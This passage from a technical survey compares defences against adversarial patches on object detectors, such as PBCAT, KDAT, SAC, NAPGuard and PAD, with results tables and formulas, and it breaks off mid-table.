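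Li and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table gives person AP at an IoU of 0.5 for Faster R-CNN, with patches and textures optimised against each version. The noise-only detector, AdvOD, comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint noise only (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
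| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches alone did not improve detection against textures, or even against AdvPatch. A texture changes most of the person's clothing, so a detector that has learned to work around one small square still has almost nothing it can use. Training with larger patches also failed. In a version with 16 sub-patches, doubling the side of the square lowered AP from 78.3 to 63.4 against AdvPatch and from 50.8 to 24.6 against AdvTexture. Li and colleagues suggest that a large, strong patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn anything from it. Faint noise covers the whole object but leaves it recognisable.

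Adding square patches to the noise gave lower scores on both textures than noise alone, so noise does not fully explain the improvement. The improvement depended on choosing the sub-patches by their effect on the loss. When Li and colleagues kept a random half instead, AP against AdvTexture was only 14.2. Choosing by loss may help because the selected pieces lie scattered over the square, so the training images look less like a single patch and a little more like a texture.

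PBCAT is sensitive to its settings. Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of half cut AP against AdvTexture from 60.2 to 19.0. Li and colleagues compared settings on the same three attacks they used for the main results, so those results may overstate how well the final version works. Still, PBCAT had never trained on a texture, and its scores come from attacks adapted to the defence. In the same test, the best of ten defences without adversarial training reached an AP of 64.4 against AdvPatch and 6.0 against AdvTexture.

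PBCAT also worked on two other detectors, though less evenly. On the one-stage FCOS, it raised AP only from 53.9 to 58.0 against AdvPatch, but from 0 to 55.1 against AdvTexture. On DN-DETR, a transformer, it raised AP from 2.4 to 56.3 against AdvPatch and from 0.3 to 16.8 against AdvTexture. Patches optimised on an ordinary Faster R-CNN barely affected the retrained version. Against T-SEA patches, for example, retraining raised AP from 31.7 to 90.9.

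### KDAT: learning from a copy that sees no patches

KDAT, the method of Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, fine-tunes a trained detector on a small set of images. It makes two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and it receives only clean images. The student receives each clean image and several patched versions of it, and learns to match the teacher's outputs and internal values for the clean image on all of them. This kind of training is called knowledge distillation.

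The loss has four parts with adjustable weights:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha_1\mathcal{L}_{OD}+\alpha_2\mathcal{L}_{FM}+\alpha_3\mathcal{L}_{CLS}+\alpha_4\mathcal{L}_{FA}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{OD}$ is the detector's ordinary loss, which compares the student's boxes and classes with the correct ones. No other part needs labels.
- $\mathcal{L}_{FM}$ compares internal features, the numbers by which the network represents the image before it predicts any boxes. For a patched image, the teacher gets the clean image with a black shape where the patch would be. The student therefore learns to ignore the patch and does not have to guess what is behind it.
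- $\mathcal{L}_{CLS}$ compares class probabilities. It pairs up predictions by the student and the teacher that cover the same area, measured by IoU, and penalises differences in the probabilities they assign to every class.
- $\mathcal{L}_{FA}$ depends on the type of detector. For Faster R-CNN it compares objectness scores, and for DETR it compares the embeddings, the lists of numbers from which the transformer predicts its boxes.

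Each part has one term for clean images and one for patched images, each with its own weight. If the student does better than the teacher on a clean image, KDAT uses the student's own values on that image as the target.

For the COCO tests, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues tuned each detector on 200 images. They used patches of several shapes and sizes, and only patched images that had fooled the original detector. They trained on the DPatch attack and tested on DPatch and two others, Google and M-PGD. The table gives mAP on attacked images, with the retrained detectors above the four defences that act at inference time. "Adversarial training" means plain retraining on patches made with PGD.

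| Defence | DETR: DPatch | DETR: Google | DETR: M-PGD | Faster R-CNN: DPatch | Faster R-CNN: Google | Faster R-CNN: M-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 31.0 | 32.7 | 22.9 | 16.4 | 22.3 |
| Adversarial training | 47.0 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 28.5 | 20.1 | 32.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | 47.5 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.4 | 30.9 | 33.1 |
| KDAT | 50.1 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 34.4 | 31.6 | 34.3 |
| LGS | 44.0 | 36.0 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
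| SAC | 42.6 | 34.8 | 38.2 | 31.5 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| ObjectSeeker | 40.7 | 34.8 | 36.2 | 27.9 | 30.9 | 27.9 |
| PAD | 46.2 | 33.7 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 27.2 | 36.0 |

KDAT had the highest score on DETR under every attack. On Faster R-CNN, PAD scored slightly higher than KDAT under DPatch and M-PGD, and SAC also beat KDAT under M-PGD. Averaged over the three attacks, plain adversarial training gave about three quarters of KDAT's improvement on DETR and half of it on Faster R-CNN. When Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues removed one part of the loss at a time on DETR, mAP under attack fell by at most half a point. The parts therefore seem largely redundant, since any three work nearly as well as all four.

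In this test, retrained detectors performed well against attacks they had not trained on. But DPatch, Google and M-PGD all optimise pixels freely, so their patches may have much in common. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues used more varied patches in a test on INRIA-Person. They trained detectors on three naturalistic patches and tested them on those three, on three other naturalistic patches and on four printable patches of the kind made by Thys and colleagues. The table shows the average AP for Faster R-CNN on each group.

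| Defence | Naturalistic, seen in training | Naturalistic, not seen | Printable, not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 55.4 | 52.9 |
| Adversarial training | 53.0 | 51.7 | 39.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | 72.7 | 67.4 | 48.7 |
| KDAT | 91.7 | 90.1 | 78.2 |
| LGS | 70.4 | 68.6 | 69.5 |
| SAC | 57.6 | 58.1 | 69.0 |
| ObjectSeeker | 58.1 | 60.8 | 53.6 |
| PAD | 76.6 | 79.3 | 76.5 |

All three detectors retrained on patches lost much of their accuracy on printable patches. Plain adversarial training and Ad-YOLO did worse than no defence. KDAT had the best average, but it scored 13.5 points lower on printable patches than on those used in its training. LGS and PAD, which do not train on patches, scored about the same on all three groups. Against OBJ, a printable patch that lowers objectness, LGS scored 73.9 and PAD 77.0, compared with 66.5 for KDAT. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues point out that PAD's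 designers tuned it on INRIA-Person, which may partly explain its consistent scores.

On Superstore, a set of photographs of shop products with printed patches, KDAT raised Faster R-CNN's mAP on attacked images from 56.8 to 78.8, compared with 68.1 for ObjectSeeker, the next best defence. The test set contained only 30 attacked images, and the training set had 80 of the same kind.

KDAT's designers ran these comparisons. They chose the settings of every defence on the same validation images, which is fair, but they had more reason to get the best out of KDAT than out of the other defences. The attacker in these tests never optimised a patch on a retrained detector. When Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues allowed this in a separate test, the attack needed only 8 to 10% more steps to succeed.

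### More patches and more rounds

If a detector overfits to a small set of patches, the defender can try training it on more, but patches are slow to make. In *IPG*, the usual optimisation took 49.4 hours to produce one patch for a YOLOv5 detector. *IPG* proposes incremental patch generation, which optimises a patch on about 550 randomly drawn images, saves it, then draws a new sample and continues from the saved patch. This produced 25 patches in 112.6 hours, or one every four and a half hours. The patches were somewhat weaker, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 60.0%, against 66.9% for the single patch. With 250 images per sample, the time per patch fell to about two hours and the ASR to 57.9%.

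The researchers then retrained the detector on 50 such patches, which reduced the ASR of those patches from 62.1% to 16.2%. When they ran the attack again on the retrained detector, the new patches had an ASR of 58.8%, so retraining gave almost no protection against them. Retraining also reduced the ASR of random-noise patches from 52.5% to 17.8%, which suggests that the detector had become much better at finding partly covered objects.

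Even the result on familiar patches may be misleading. The retrained detector's mAP was 75.5 on images with those patches but only 46.8 on clean images, and a patch should not make objects easier to find. The detector may have learned to use the patch as a clue to where the object is, or the test may have reused training images.

The defender could also retrain the detector each time the attacker finds new patches. Bayer and colleagues tried this with YOLOv10 and the class "person". They call a patch optimised against the ordinary detector a first-order patch. Retraining on it gives a first-order detector, attacking that detector gives a second-order patch, and so on up to fifth-order detectors and sixth-order patches. They made one new patch per round in some runs and three in others, and compared training on only the latest patches with training on all patches so far. For testing, they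 made four more patches of each order that no detector had trained on.

The baseline was the detector's score with plain grey squares in place of patches, so any further drop was due to the pattern on the patch. This baseline was an AP of 0.52, averaged over IoU cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95. When each detector trained on a single new patch, the drop averaged 0.10 across all orders of detectors and patches, and repeated rounds did not remove it. Only about half of the people in the tests wore a patch, so the effect on them was probably larger.

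When detectors were trained on three new patches per round, they resisted patches of their own order better but did worse on those of the order before, because they had partly forgotten them. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set prevented this, and higher-order detectors were then more robust on average. The next round of patches still worked, however, and the detectors recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough against such patches.

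The patches from the repeated rounds also harmed other detectors. Bayer and colleagues tested them on 21 ordinary YOLO models, from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. When training had kept all earlier patches, later patches tended to damage these models more than first-order patches did, though the damage did not increase steadily with each order.

The experiment does not show whether the defender would eventually gain the advantage. Each patch took 3.5 hours, so Bayer and colleagues could not run many more rounds. They also caution that they optimised patches on INRIA-Person but trained and tested the detectors on COCO, with patches of different sizes at each stage. Other settings might give stronger patches or more robust detectors.

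### One detector, and no proof

Retraining adds no noticeable time per image because it leaves the detector's structure unchanged, or nearly unchanged in the case of Ad-YOLO. The resistance is in the detector's own weights, so an attacker has no separate module to bypass. With SAC, a patch that the segmentation network misses reaches a detector that was not trained to resist patches.

Retraining cannot prove that a detector is robust, because nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly. Gradient steps find a patch that raises the loss for the current weights, but not necessarily the worst one, so the loss on that patch is a lower bound on the loss an attacker could cause. A detector may do well on every patch it was trained on and still fail on one that the search missed. Gittings and colleagues found such patches when they attacked their retrained Faster R-CNN again.

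The protection also applies only to the weights that were trained. Li and colleagues had to train Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR separately, for 38 to 48 hours each on eight graphics cards. PBCAT starts from a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, that has already been adversarially trained on a large image collection. Such backbones exist for common designs but not for those in current YOLO models, so Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family because they considered training one beyond the scope of their work. KDAT needs less computation, but its designers have to adapt $\mathcal{L}_{FA}$ to each new family of detectors or do without it.

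## Defences that run on every input but learn from known patches

A defender who cannot retrain the detector can use a mixed defence, such as a separate network trained on known patches. SAC and NAPGuard learn to find patches, while adversarial pixel masking learns to remove whatever makes the detector fail. The canary and woodpecker defence inserts its own patches and checks how the detector responds.

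### SAC: marking the patch and completing its shape

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) built *Segment and Complete* (SAC) around a segmenter, a network that gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a patch. For each of two datasets, COCO and the overhead images of xView, they attacked Faster R-CNN to make 55,000 images with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels. Because they had placed the patches themselves, they knew the correct mask for every image and could penalise the segmenter for each wrong pixel. During training they replaced 30% of the patched images with clean ones, so that the segmenter also learned not to mark patches in clean images.

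A segmenter trained only on a fixed collection is easy to evade, so the next stage attacks the segmenter itself:

$$\hat{\delta}=\arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{seg}\big(S(A(x,\delta,l)),\,m\big)$$

Here $S$ is the segmenter, $l$ the patch's location, $m$ the correct mask and $\mathcal{L}_{seg}$ the error over all pixels. The result is the patch for which the segmenter's error is largest, and the segmenter then trains on it. Liu and colleagues call this self adversarial training. It needs no object labels and does not involve the detector, which also makes it faster. One pass through the COCO training images took eight hours on ten graphics cards, compared with 32 hours for adversarial training of the detector.

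The segmenter can still miss part of a patch, and the remainder may be enough to disrupt the detector. If the defender knows that patches are squares with sides of $s$ pixels, SAC can fill in the gaps. It compares the segmenter's mask $\hat{m}$ with the mask $m_{sq}$ of every possible square and keeps each square for which

$$\frac{d_H(\hat{m},\,m_{sq})}{s^{2}}\le\gamma$$

where $d_H$, the Hamming distance, is the number of pixels in which two masks differ. SAC then blacks out all the squares it has kept. Suppose a patch covers 10,000 pixels, and the segmenter misses 2,000 of them and wrongly marks 500 elsewhere. The masks differ in 2,500 pixels, a quarter of the patch's area. With $\gamma$ at 0.25 or more, the true square is one of those kept, so SAC is certain to remove the entire patch.

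This guarantee depends on the segmenter's accuracy. Nobody has proved a limit on how many pixels an attacker can make the segmenter miss, so SAC is not a certified defence.

In practice, the defender doesn't know the size of the patch or the right value of $\gamma$. On COCO, SAC tries five sizes, from 25 to 125 pixels. It starts with $\gamma$ at 0.1 and raises it until a square qualifies. If none does after 15 steps, it passes the image on as clean. $\gamma$ has to stay below 1, since at 1 every square would qualify even with an empty mask, and SAC would black out the whole image. This search weakens the guarantee, because a wrong square may qualify early and stop the search before $\gamma$ is high enough to include the real patch. To cover patches that are not square, SAC also blacks out the pixels the segmenter marked.

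Liu and colleagues tested how much each stage contributed by attacking each version of the defence with patches optimised against it. The table gives mAP with patches of 100 by 100 pixels.

| Version | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter trained on the fixed collection | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| With self adversarial training | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| With shape completion as well | 44.0 | 22.1 |
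| *Clean images, full defence* | *49.0* | *27.2* |

Most of the improvement on COCO came from self adversarial training, while each stage added 4 to 7 points on xView. The attacks in this test may not have been the strongest possible, since Zheng and colleagues later found SAC easy to bypass.

SAC also kept its mAP on COCO above 40 under DPatch and MIM, two attacks it had not trained on, and it remained effective against circular, triangular and other patch shapes. But like KDAT's test on COCO, this test used only attacks that optimise pixels freely, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of patch. For printed patches, Liu and colleagues trained a segmenter on photographs of 54 APRICOT patches and tested it on 138 photographs of six others. The attack success rate fell from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 photographs to 3, which is too few to conclude much about new patches.

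### NAPGuard: an object detector for patches

*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an ordinary object detector with its classes removed, trained to find only patches. Unlike Ad-YOLO, it is a separate network and leaves the protected detector unchanged.

Its designers wanted to catch naturalistic patches. They started from earlier findings that the harmful part of an adversarial example lies mainly in the high frequencies, meaning fine texture and sharp edges. In their view, naturalistic patches are hard to find because their high frequencies resemble those of the surroundings. They therefore added a sharpened copy $G(x)$ of each training image:

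$$G(x)=x-\nabla^{2}x,\qquad \mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{d}(x)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{d}(G(x))+\beta\,\|F(x)-F(G(x))\|^{2}$$

- $\nabla^{2}x$ measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours. Subtracting it exaggerates fine detail everywhere, so that the surroundings look more like the patch.
- $\mathcal{L}_{d}$ is the patch detector's ordinary loss, here for the original and the sharpened image.
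- $F$ stands for the network's internal features. The last term rewards the network for representing both images alike.
- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

At inference time, NAPGuard filters the image to isolate its low frequencies, then blurs the regions where they are strongest. This is intended to suppress natural-looking content so that the harmful pattern stands out.

The training images come from GAP, a dataset of 9,266 images with 25 patches, 15 of them naturalistic. Wu and colleagues report that NAPGuard's AP on naturalistic patches is 60.24 points higher on average than that of earlier methods. This AP measures how well a method finds patches, and it requires a box around each one. Defences like LGS mark irregular areas, which fit boxes badly. In the same paper, LGS found AdvPatch patches with an AP of only 8.33, yet it raised the average person AP in the APDE benchmark from 30.74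 to 71.58. NAPGuard raised it to 75.94, only about four points more than LGS.

Patch shape seems to have little effect on NAPGuard's performance in tests by Zheng and colleagues. Person AP with NAPGuard was 78.5 under square T-SEA patches, 75.5 under round ones and 74.1 under dog-shaped ones. The lowest score by far, 52.2, was under AdvCloak, whose patches are rectangles. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless say that NAPGuard does worse on irregular shapes because it can only draw rectangles and was trained only on rectangular patches.

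### Adversarial pixel masking: a filter in front of a frozen detector

SAC and NAPGuard need to be told where the training patches are. Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, trained a filter without this information. Their network, MaskNet, gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the defence multiplies the image by these values before passing it to the detector. A value of 1 leaves a pixel alone and a value of 0 turns it black. Training solves

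$$\xi^{*}=\arg\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{d}\big(f_{\theta}(x'\odot g_{\xi}(x')),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $x'$ is the image with patch $\delta$, $g_{\xi}$ is MaskNet and $\xi$ its weights. This is the min-max problem of adversarial training, except that the defender changes $\xi$ while the detector's weights $\theta$ stay fixed. MaskNet learns to black out a region if this lowers the detector's loss. On clean images, masking mostly raises the loss, so it learns to let them through.

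The method works with different detector designs, but the defender needs the detector's weights to compute gradients during training. It is therefore not detector-agnostic in the sense used here, although Chiang and colleagues describe it as agnostic to the detector's architecture and weights.

With a frozen YOLOv3 on COCO, the filter raised mAP under a 30-step attack from 26.1 to 46.8 and lowered clean mAP only from 52.3 to 52.0. Under attack, adversarial training of the same detector reached 41.9, and LGS, which is not trained on patches, reached 44.0. The filter's lead over LGS grew when the attacker made the patches smoother, with the filter at 46.3 and LGS at 39.5.

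The results on INRIA-Person look better still, but in the main test Chiang and colleagues also let the detector's weights change, because the dataset is small. The two versions can be compared directly:

| Version | Clean | Noise patch | 30-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.4 | 84.9 | 0.5 |
| MaskNet, detector frozen | 83.0 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| MaskNet, detector retrained too | 87.8 | 92.2 | 89.4 |

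The frozen version still stopped nearly all the damage but lost 4.4 points on clean images. The retrained version found people more easily with patches than without. Chiang and colleagues saw the same pattern in plain adversarial training and suspected that the detector was using the patch as a sign of a person. They argue that masking prevents this because a blacked-out patch contains only zeros. But masking leaves a black square in the middle of every attacked person, and a retrained detector could learn to use that square as a sign of a person.

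MaskNet was trained only on square patches of one relative size, always at the middle of the person. Under a 50-step attack, AP was 88.6 with such patches and between 81.0 and 82.5 when the attacker changed their position, size or proportions. The filter still worked on the changed patches, but enlarging the patch by 12.5% was enough to lower AP by six points.

### Canaries and woodpeckers

The defensive patches in *Fight Fire with Fire* rely on the fact that the detector usually still lists a hidden person as a candidate, with a score too low to report. The defence works as follows:

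1. Run the detector and look for suppressed boxes. For YOLO models, these have a score above 0.05 but below the usual threshold. If there are none, accept the image as clean.
2. Paste a canary near each suppressed box. This is a picture of something unlikely to appear in the scene, such as a zebra. Run the detector again, and raise an alarm if it misses a canary.
3. If it finds every canary, paste a woodpecker in the same places instead. Raise an alarm if a person appears who was not in the first output.

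The defender computes both patches from pairs of clean and attacked images. For a canary, the loss is $\lambda_{c}\mathcal{L}_{benign}-\mathcal{L}_{adv}$, where the two terms measure how badly the detector finds the canary in clean and attacked images respectively. Minimising it gives a picture that the detector recognises in clean images but misses near an adversarial patch. The weight $\lambda_{c}$ is 2, to keep the canary from becoming so fragile that it causes constant false alarms. A woodpecker starts as random noise, and its loss is $\lambda_{w}\mathcal{L}_{benign}+\mathcal{L}_{adv}$, where the terms measure how badly the detector finds the people. Minimising this loss gives a patch that makes the detector find people the adversarial patch had hidden. Plain black, grey or noisy squares did not have this effect, so covering part of the adversarial patch does not explain it.

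For training, the defender used only 120 images attacked with AdvPatch for YOLOv2 and only 16 attacked with TC-EGA for Faster R-CNN. The researchers then tested the defence on four kinds of attack and retrained SAC on the same known attacks for comparison. The table gives the F1 score of the alarms, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result.

| Defence | Known attacks | Unknown attacks |
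|---|---|---|
| Canary only | 0.953 | 0.926 |
| Woodpecker only | 0.895 | 0.873 |
| Both | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| SAC, retrained | 0.828 | 0.037 |

SAC missed almost every patch from an unknown attack and had trouble with new patches from a known one. On 100 images, each with a separate patch made using AdvPatch, SAC's F1 score was 0.347, whereas canary and woodpecker together caught every patch.

*Fight Fire with Fire* suggests that different attacks produce different patterns but disturb the detector in similar ways. If so, a canary carries over to new attacks because it responds to a patch's effect on the detector, whereas a segmenter has to recognise the patch by its appearance. A mixed defence may therefore still work on unfamiliar patches if it learns something the attacks have in common.

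The canary raises an alarm but does not repair the image, and the combined defence raised false alarms on 5.5% of clean images, compared with 0.4% for SAC. The canary's training also ties it to one detector and, to some extent, to one class. A canary made for people had an F1 score of 0.786 on attacked bicycles, while one made for bicycles scored 0.920.

### Why naturalistic patches get through

Naturalistic patches lower AP less than other patches do, so a defence has less AP to regain. The table therefore gives the share of lost AP that each defence regained, calculated from Zheng and colleagues' averages, with the clean average of 92.70 counted as full recovery.

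| Attack | AP without defence | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 22% | 35% | 76% |
| TC-EGA | 44.4 | 30% | 41% | 49% |
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 31% | 40% | 69% |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 73.5 | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | 71.2 | 1% | 4% | 13% |

The three defences that learn from patches all did worse on the naturalistic ones, even after this correction. PAD, which does not learn from patches, regained 50% and 62% of the loss under the two naturalistic attacks and 59% to 66% under the others.

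Zheng and colleagues tested NAPGuard's explanation by measuring the frequencies in patches from all five attacks, and found little difference in the high frequencies between naturalistic patches and the rest. They then compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which runs two sets of images through a standard network and measures how far apart the resulting features are. T-SEA, TC-EGA and AdvPatch patches were close to one another, and the naturalistic ones were further away. They concluded that naturalistic patches are hard to catch because they come from a different distribution, not because of their frequencies.

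The correlation with distance comes from only five attacks and doesn't establish the cause, but one exception supports the distance explanation. The patches that TC-EGA produced for YOLOv2 don't look natural, yet they also lie far from the others and get past NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. In contrast, a difference in the patch's purpose mattered little in an appearing attack on YOLOv2. NAPGuard learned from patches that hide people, but it still cut the AP of a patch that imitates a person from 35.4 to 1.0.

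### What more varied training patches add

If unfamiliarity is the problem, training on more varied patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on APDE and measured person AP before and after:

| Defence | Average over five attacks in the training set | AdvCloak (left out) | AdvTshirt (left out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.0 → 73.9 | 4.2 → 71.3 | 34.3 → 64.5 |
| Ad-YOLO | 67.6 → 74.2 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 8.2 → 37.5 |
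| NAPGuard | 76.2 → 85.6 | 52.2 → 73.2 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

After retraining, NAPGuard scored between 85.1 and 86.3 on all five attacks in the training set, including the two naturalistic ones. Natural-looking patches are evidently not much harder to find once the defence has been trained on similar ones.

Zheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.09 points of AP@0.5 across 21 results, from three defences each tested against seven attacks. The results vary widely. The gain averages 9.6 points on the attacks in the training set and 28.7 on the two left out. Much of this difference comes from SAC's gain of 67 points on AdvCloak, without which the overall average is 12.5. The left-out attacks also had far more room for improvement. Ad-YOLO still did poorly on both after retraining.

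The choice of patches matters more than their number. APRICOT contains 60 patches and GAP only 25, but Zheng and colleagues found that retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT lowered its AP from 52.2 to 43.9 on AdvCloak and from 50.2 to 41.3 on AdvTshirt. SAC retrained on GAP reached 63.2 on AdvCloak, not far below its score with APDE, and 45.1 on AdvTshirt, well below its score with APDE. APRICOT's patches make a detector report objects that aren't there, and its images are photographs of printed patches in real scenes. GAP and APDE, like the test, paste patches onto people in images from INRIA-Person and COCO. Some of the benefit of retraining on APDE may therefore come from its resemblance to the test, and a defender with different cameras and scenes might gain less.

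A defence that recognises patches by their appearance examines every image, but it can be expected to catch only patches that resemble those in its training set. The best available estimate of its performance against a new attack is its score on attacks kept out of training. The three retrained defences scored between 22 and 73 on such attacks.

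## Online defences that use no examples of the attack

Each defence built without example patches relies on its own assumption about how a patch differs from the rest of the picture. For instance, it may assume that a patch has more sharp edges than ordinary objects, or that a network trained on ordinary photographs can't redraw it. The defence can therefore miss an unusual patch, or delete an ordinary object that happens to fit the assumption.

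Most of these defences need only the image, and they work by covering or redrawing suspicious pixels. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classes such methods as online defences and adversarial training as an offline one, though it also counts SAC as online. According to the paper, offline defences are faster but can be limited to known threats, while online defences apply more broadly but take extra time per image.

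### Sharp edges and high entropy

Local gradients smoothing (LGS) assumes that a patch has many abrupt pixel changes in a small area. It divides the image into overlapping blocks, measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours, and smooths the blocks where these differences exceed a threshold. The comparison in *PAD* used blocks 30 pixels wide and a threshold of 0.1.

LGS can miss a smooth patch, and it can mistake the edges in an ordinary photograph for a patch. *PAD* shows LGS erasing edge lines in the scene while leaving a naturalistic patch in place. Against the printable OBJ patch on the detector YOLOv5s, LGS lowered AP from 28.5 to 18.2.

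Jedi assumes instead that patches have high entropy. For a block of pixels, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of pixels with value $v$. Jedi marks regions of high entropy, completes their shape with an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it), and fills in the marked area.

Here is how the formula works on four made-up blocks of 16 pixels each:

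| Block | Shades of grey | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Flat wall | One shade, 16 pixels | 0 bits |
| Naturalistic patch, part of a dog's coat | Four shades, with 8, 4, 2 and 2 pixels | 1.75 bits |
| Leaves in the background | Eight shades, 2 pixels each | 3 bits |
| Noisy patch | 16 shades, 1 pixel each | 4 bits |

For the naturalistic patch, the sum is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. A threshold of 3.5 bits catches only the noisy patch. No single threshold separates both patches from both pieces of background, because catching the naturalistic patch requires a threshold below 1.75 bits, and Jedi then also marks the leaves.

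The formula in the example ignores how the pixels are arranged, so a smooth ramp of 16 shades would also score 4 bits. Jedi instead uses a two-dimensional form of entropy which, according to Lin and colleagues, mainly reflects how strongly pixels change. Jedi therefore shares some of LGS's trouble with smooth patches and busy backgrounds.

Busy backgrounds may be a bigger problem for Jedi than natural-looking patches. *PAD* counts a patch as located if the defence's mask covers at least half of it. By that measure, Jedi located 27 to 36% of naturalistic patches and 29 to 35% of printable ones on Faster R-CNN, so a natural look made almost no difference. *PAD* attributes Jedi's unsteady results to high-entropy regions that are not patches, as do Lin and colleagues.

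Jedi's performance also depends on its settings. Two research groups tested it with Faster R-CNN on INRIA-Person against patches made with Thys and colleagues' method. Without a defence, the patches left an AP of 50 or 51 in both tests. With Jedi, AP was 61.4 in *PAD* and 84.2 in the test by Ma and colleagues. The detectors and patches were not identical, but the gap is large enough to make any single score for Jedi doubtful. *PAD* reports that Jedi's default settings worked less well and that the *PAD* researchers retuned them for some patches.

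A defence can succeed without finding much of the patch. When DPatch put a patch of 75 by 75 pixels in the corner of each image, Jedi located only 9% of the patches by *PAD*'s criterion, yet AP rose from 52.5 to 94.2. Lin and colleagues tested this directly by masking random pixels of an AdvPatch patch on YOLOv2:

| Share of the patch masked | 0% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
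| AP | 21.8 | 72.2 | 75.9 | 77.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

Scattered holes break up the pattern, and removing half of the pixels was enough to undo most of the attack. This agrees with what Zheng and colleagues found, that how accurately a defence locates patches is a poor guide to how well it protects the detector. They recommend looking at the AP of the attacked objects.

### PAD: patches that don't belong to the scene

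PAD makes two assumptions about patches, neither of which concerns what they look like on their own. The surroundings should give no information about the patch's content, a property that its designers call semantic independence. The patch should also differ from its surroundings in image quality because it came from a different source, which they call spatial heterogeneity. PAD builds a heat map for each assumption and combines them:

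1. Slide a window over the image and compute how much information it shares with the windows above, below, left and right. The average is the heat value.
2. Compress the whole image again as a JPEG at different quality levels and record how much each pixel changes.
3. Scale both maps to run from 0 to 255 and average them. Keep the 20% of pixels with the highest values, then remove isolated specks and fill small gaps.
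4. Outline every region in the picture with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation network that has not been trained to recognise patches. Black out each region if the remaining heat map covers more than half of it.

The last step uses SAM to give the mask clean edges, so the heat map only has to be in roughly the right place.

#### Shared information

PAD measures shared information as mutual information:

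$$I(A;B)=H(A)-H(A|B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are neighbouring windows, and $H(A|B)$ is the uncertainty about $A$ that remains once $B$ is known. Two windows on the same brick wall should share a lot of information, while a window on a patch should share little with the wall next to it. This is meant to solve Jedi's problem with busy backgrounds, because a window of leaves has high entropy but shares information with the leaves beside it.

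The published formulas don't quite match this reasoning. They use mutual information itself as the heat value, and the later steps keep the highest values, so they select windows that share *more* with their neighbours. The code may simply reverse the map. If it doesn't, the map could still pick out noisy patches, because mutual information estimated from so few pixels mostly reflects how varied the windows are. For example, two unrelated windows of 16 pixels might each contain 16 different shades. Each pixel position then has a different pair of shades, so the formula gives $\log_2\frac{1/16}{(1/16)(1/16)}=4$ bits, the highest value possible. Two flat windows give 0. This would bring PAD closer to Jedi than its description suggests.

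#### Compression

JPEG compression describes each small block of the image by the strength of coarse and fine patterns in it. It divides each strength $F$ by a step size $Q$ and rounds the result:

$$F_q=\mathrm{round}(F/Q)$$

Suppose compression with a step of 10 rounded a strength of 37 in the original scene to 4 steps, which decodes as 40. If PAD compresses the image again with the same step, 40 stays 40. A patch pasted in afterwards may still contain a 37, which changes to 40. At this setting, recompression changes the patch but not its surroundings. At a setting close to the patch's own quality, the opposite happens. PAD measures the change as the average squared difference over the colour channels.

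PAD's compression map works best on pasted patches. A camera photographs a printed patch together with the scene and compresses both in the same way, which removes much of the difference in quality. According to the PAD paper, the compression map tends to do better on digital attacks, and the information map, which measures semantic independence, tends to do better on printed ones. On YOLOv8n, with five pasted patches, the compression map alone gave an average AP of 84.0, the information map alone 78.6, and both together 84.4. Adding the information map to the compression map gained only 0.4 points in that test. Some of PAD's success on digital benchmarks may therefore come from the way researchers make the images.

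#### Limits and results

Ordinary objects, such as a poster on a wall or a printed logo on a shirt, can also look unrelated to their surroundings, and PAD has no way to identify them as harmless.

PAD's thresholds limit how much of an image it can black out, although *PAD* describes the method as having no limit on the proportion of the image that patches cover. The heat map keeps a fifth of the pixels, and PAD blacks out a region only if the kept pixels cover more than half of it. So if the regions don't overlap, PAD can black out at most about two fifths of an image, unless filling the gaps in the heat map enlarges it. A single patch that covers half of the image is likely to remain.

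The table shows Faster R-CNN's average AP on INRIA-Person, calculated from the results in *PAD* for two sizes of DPatch, three printable patches and six naturalistic ones.

| Defence | DPatch noise | Printable | Naturalistic |
|---|---|---|---|
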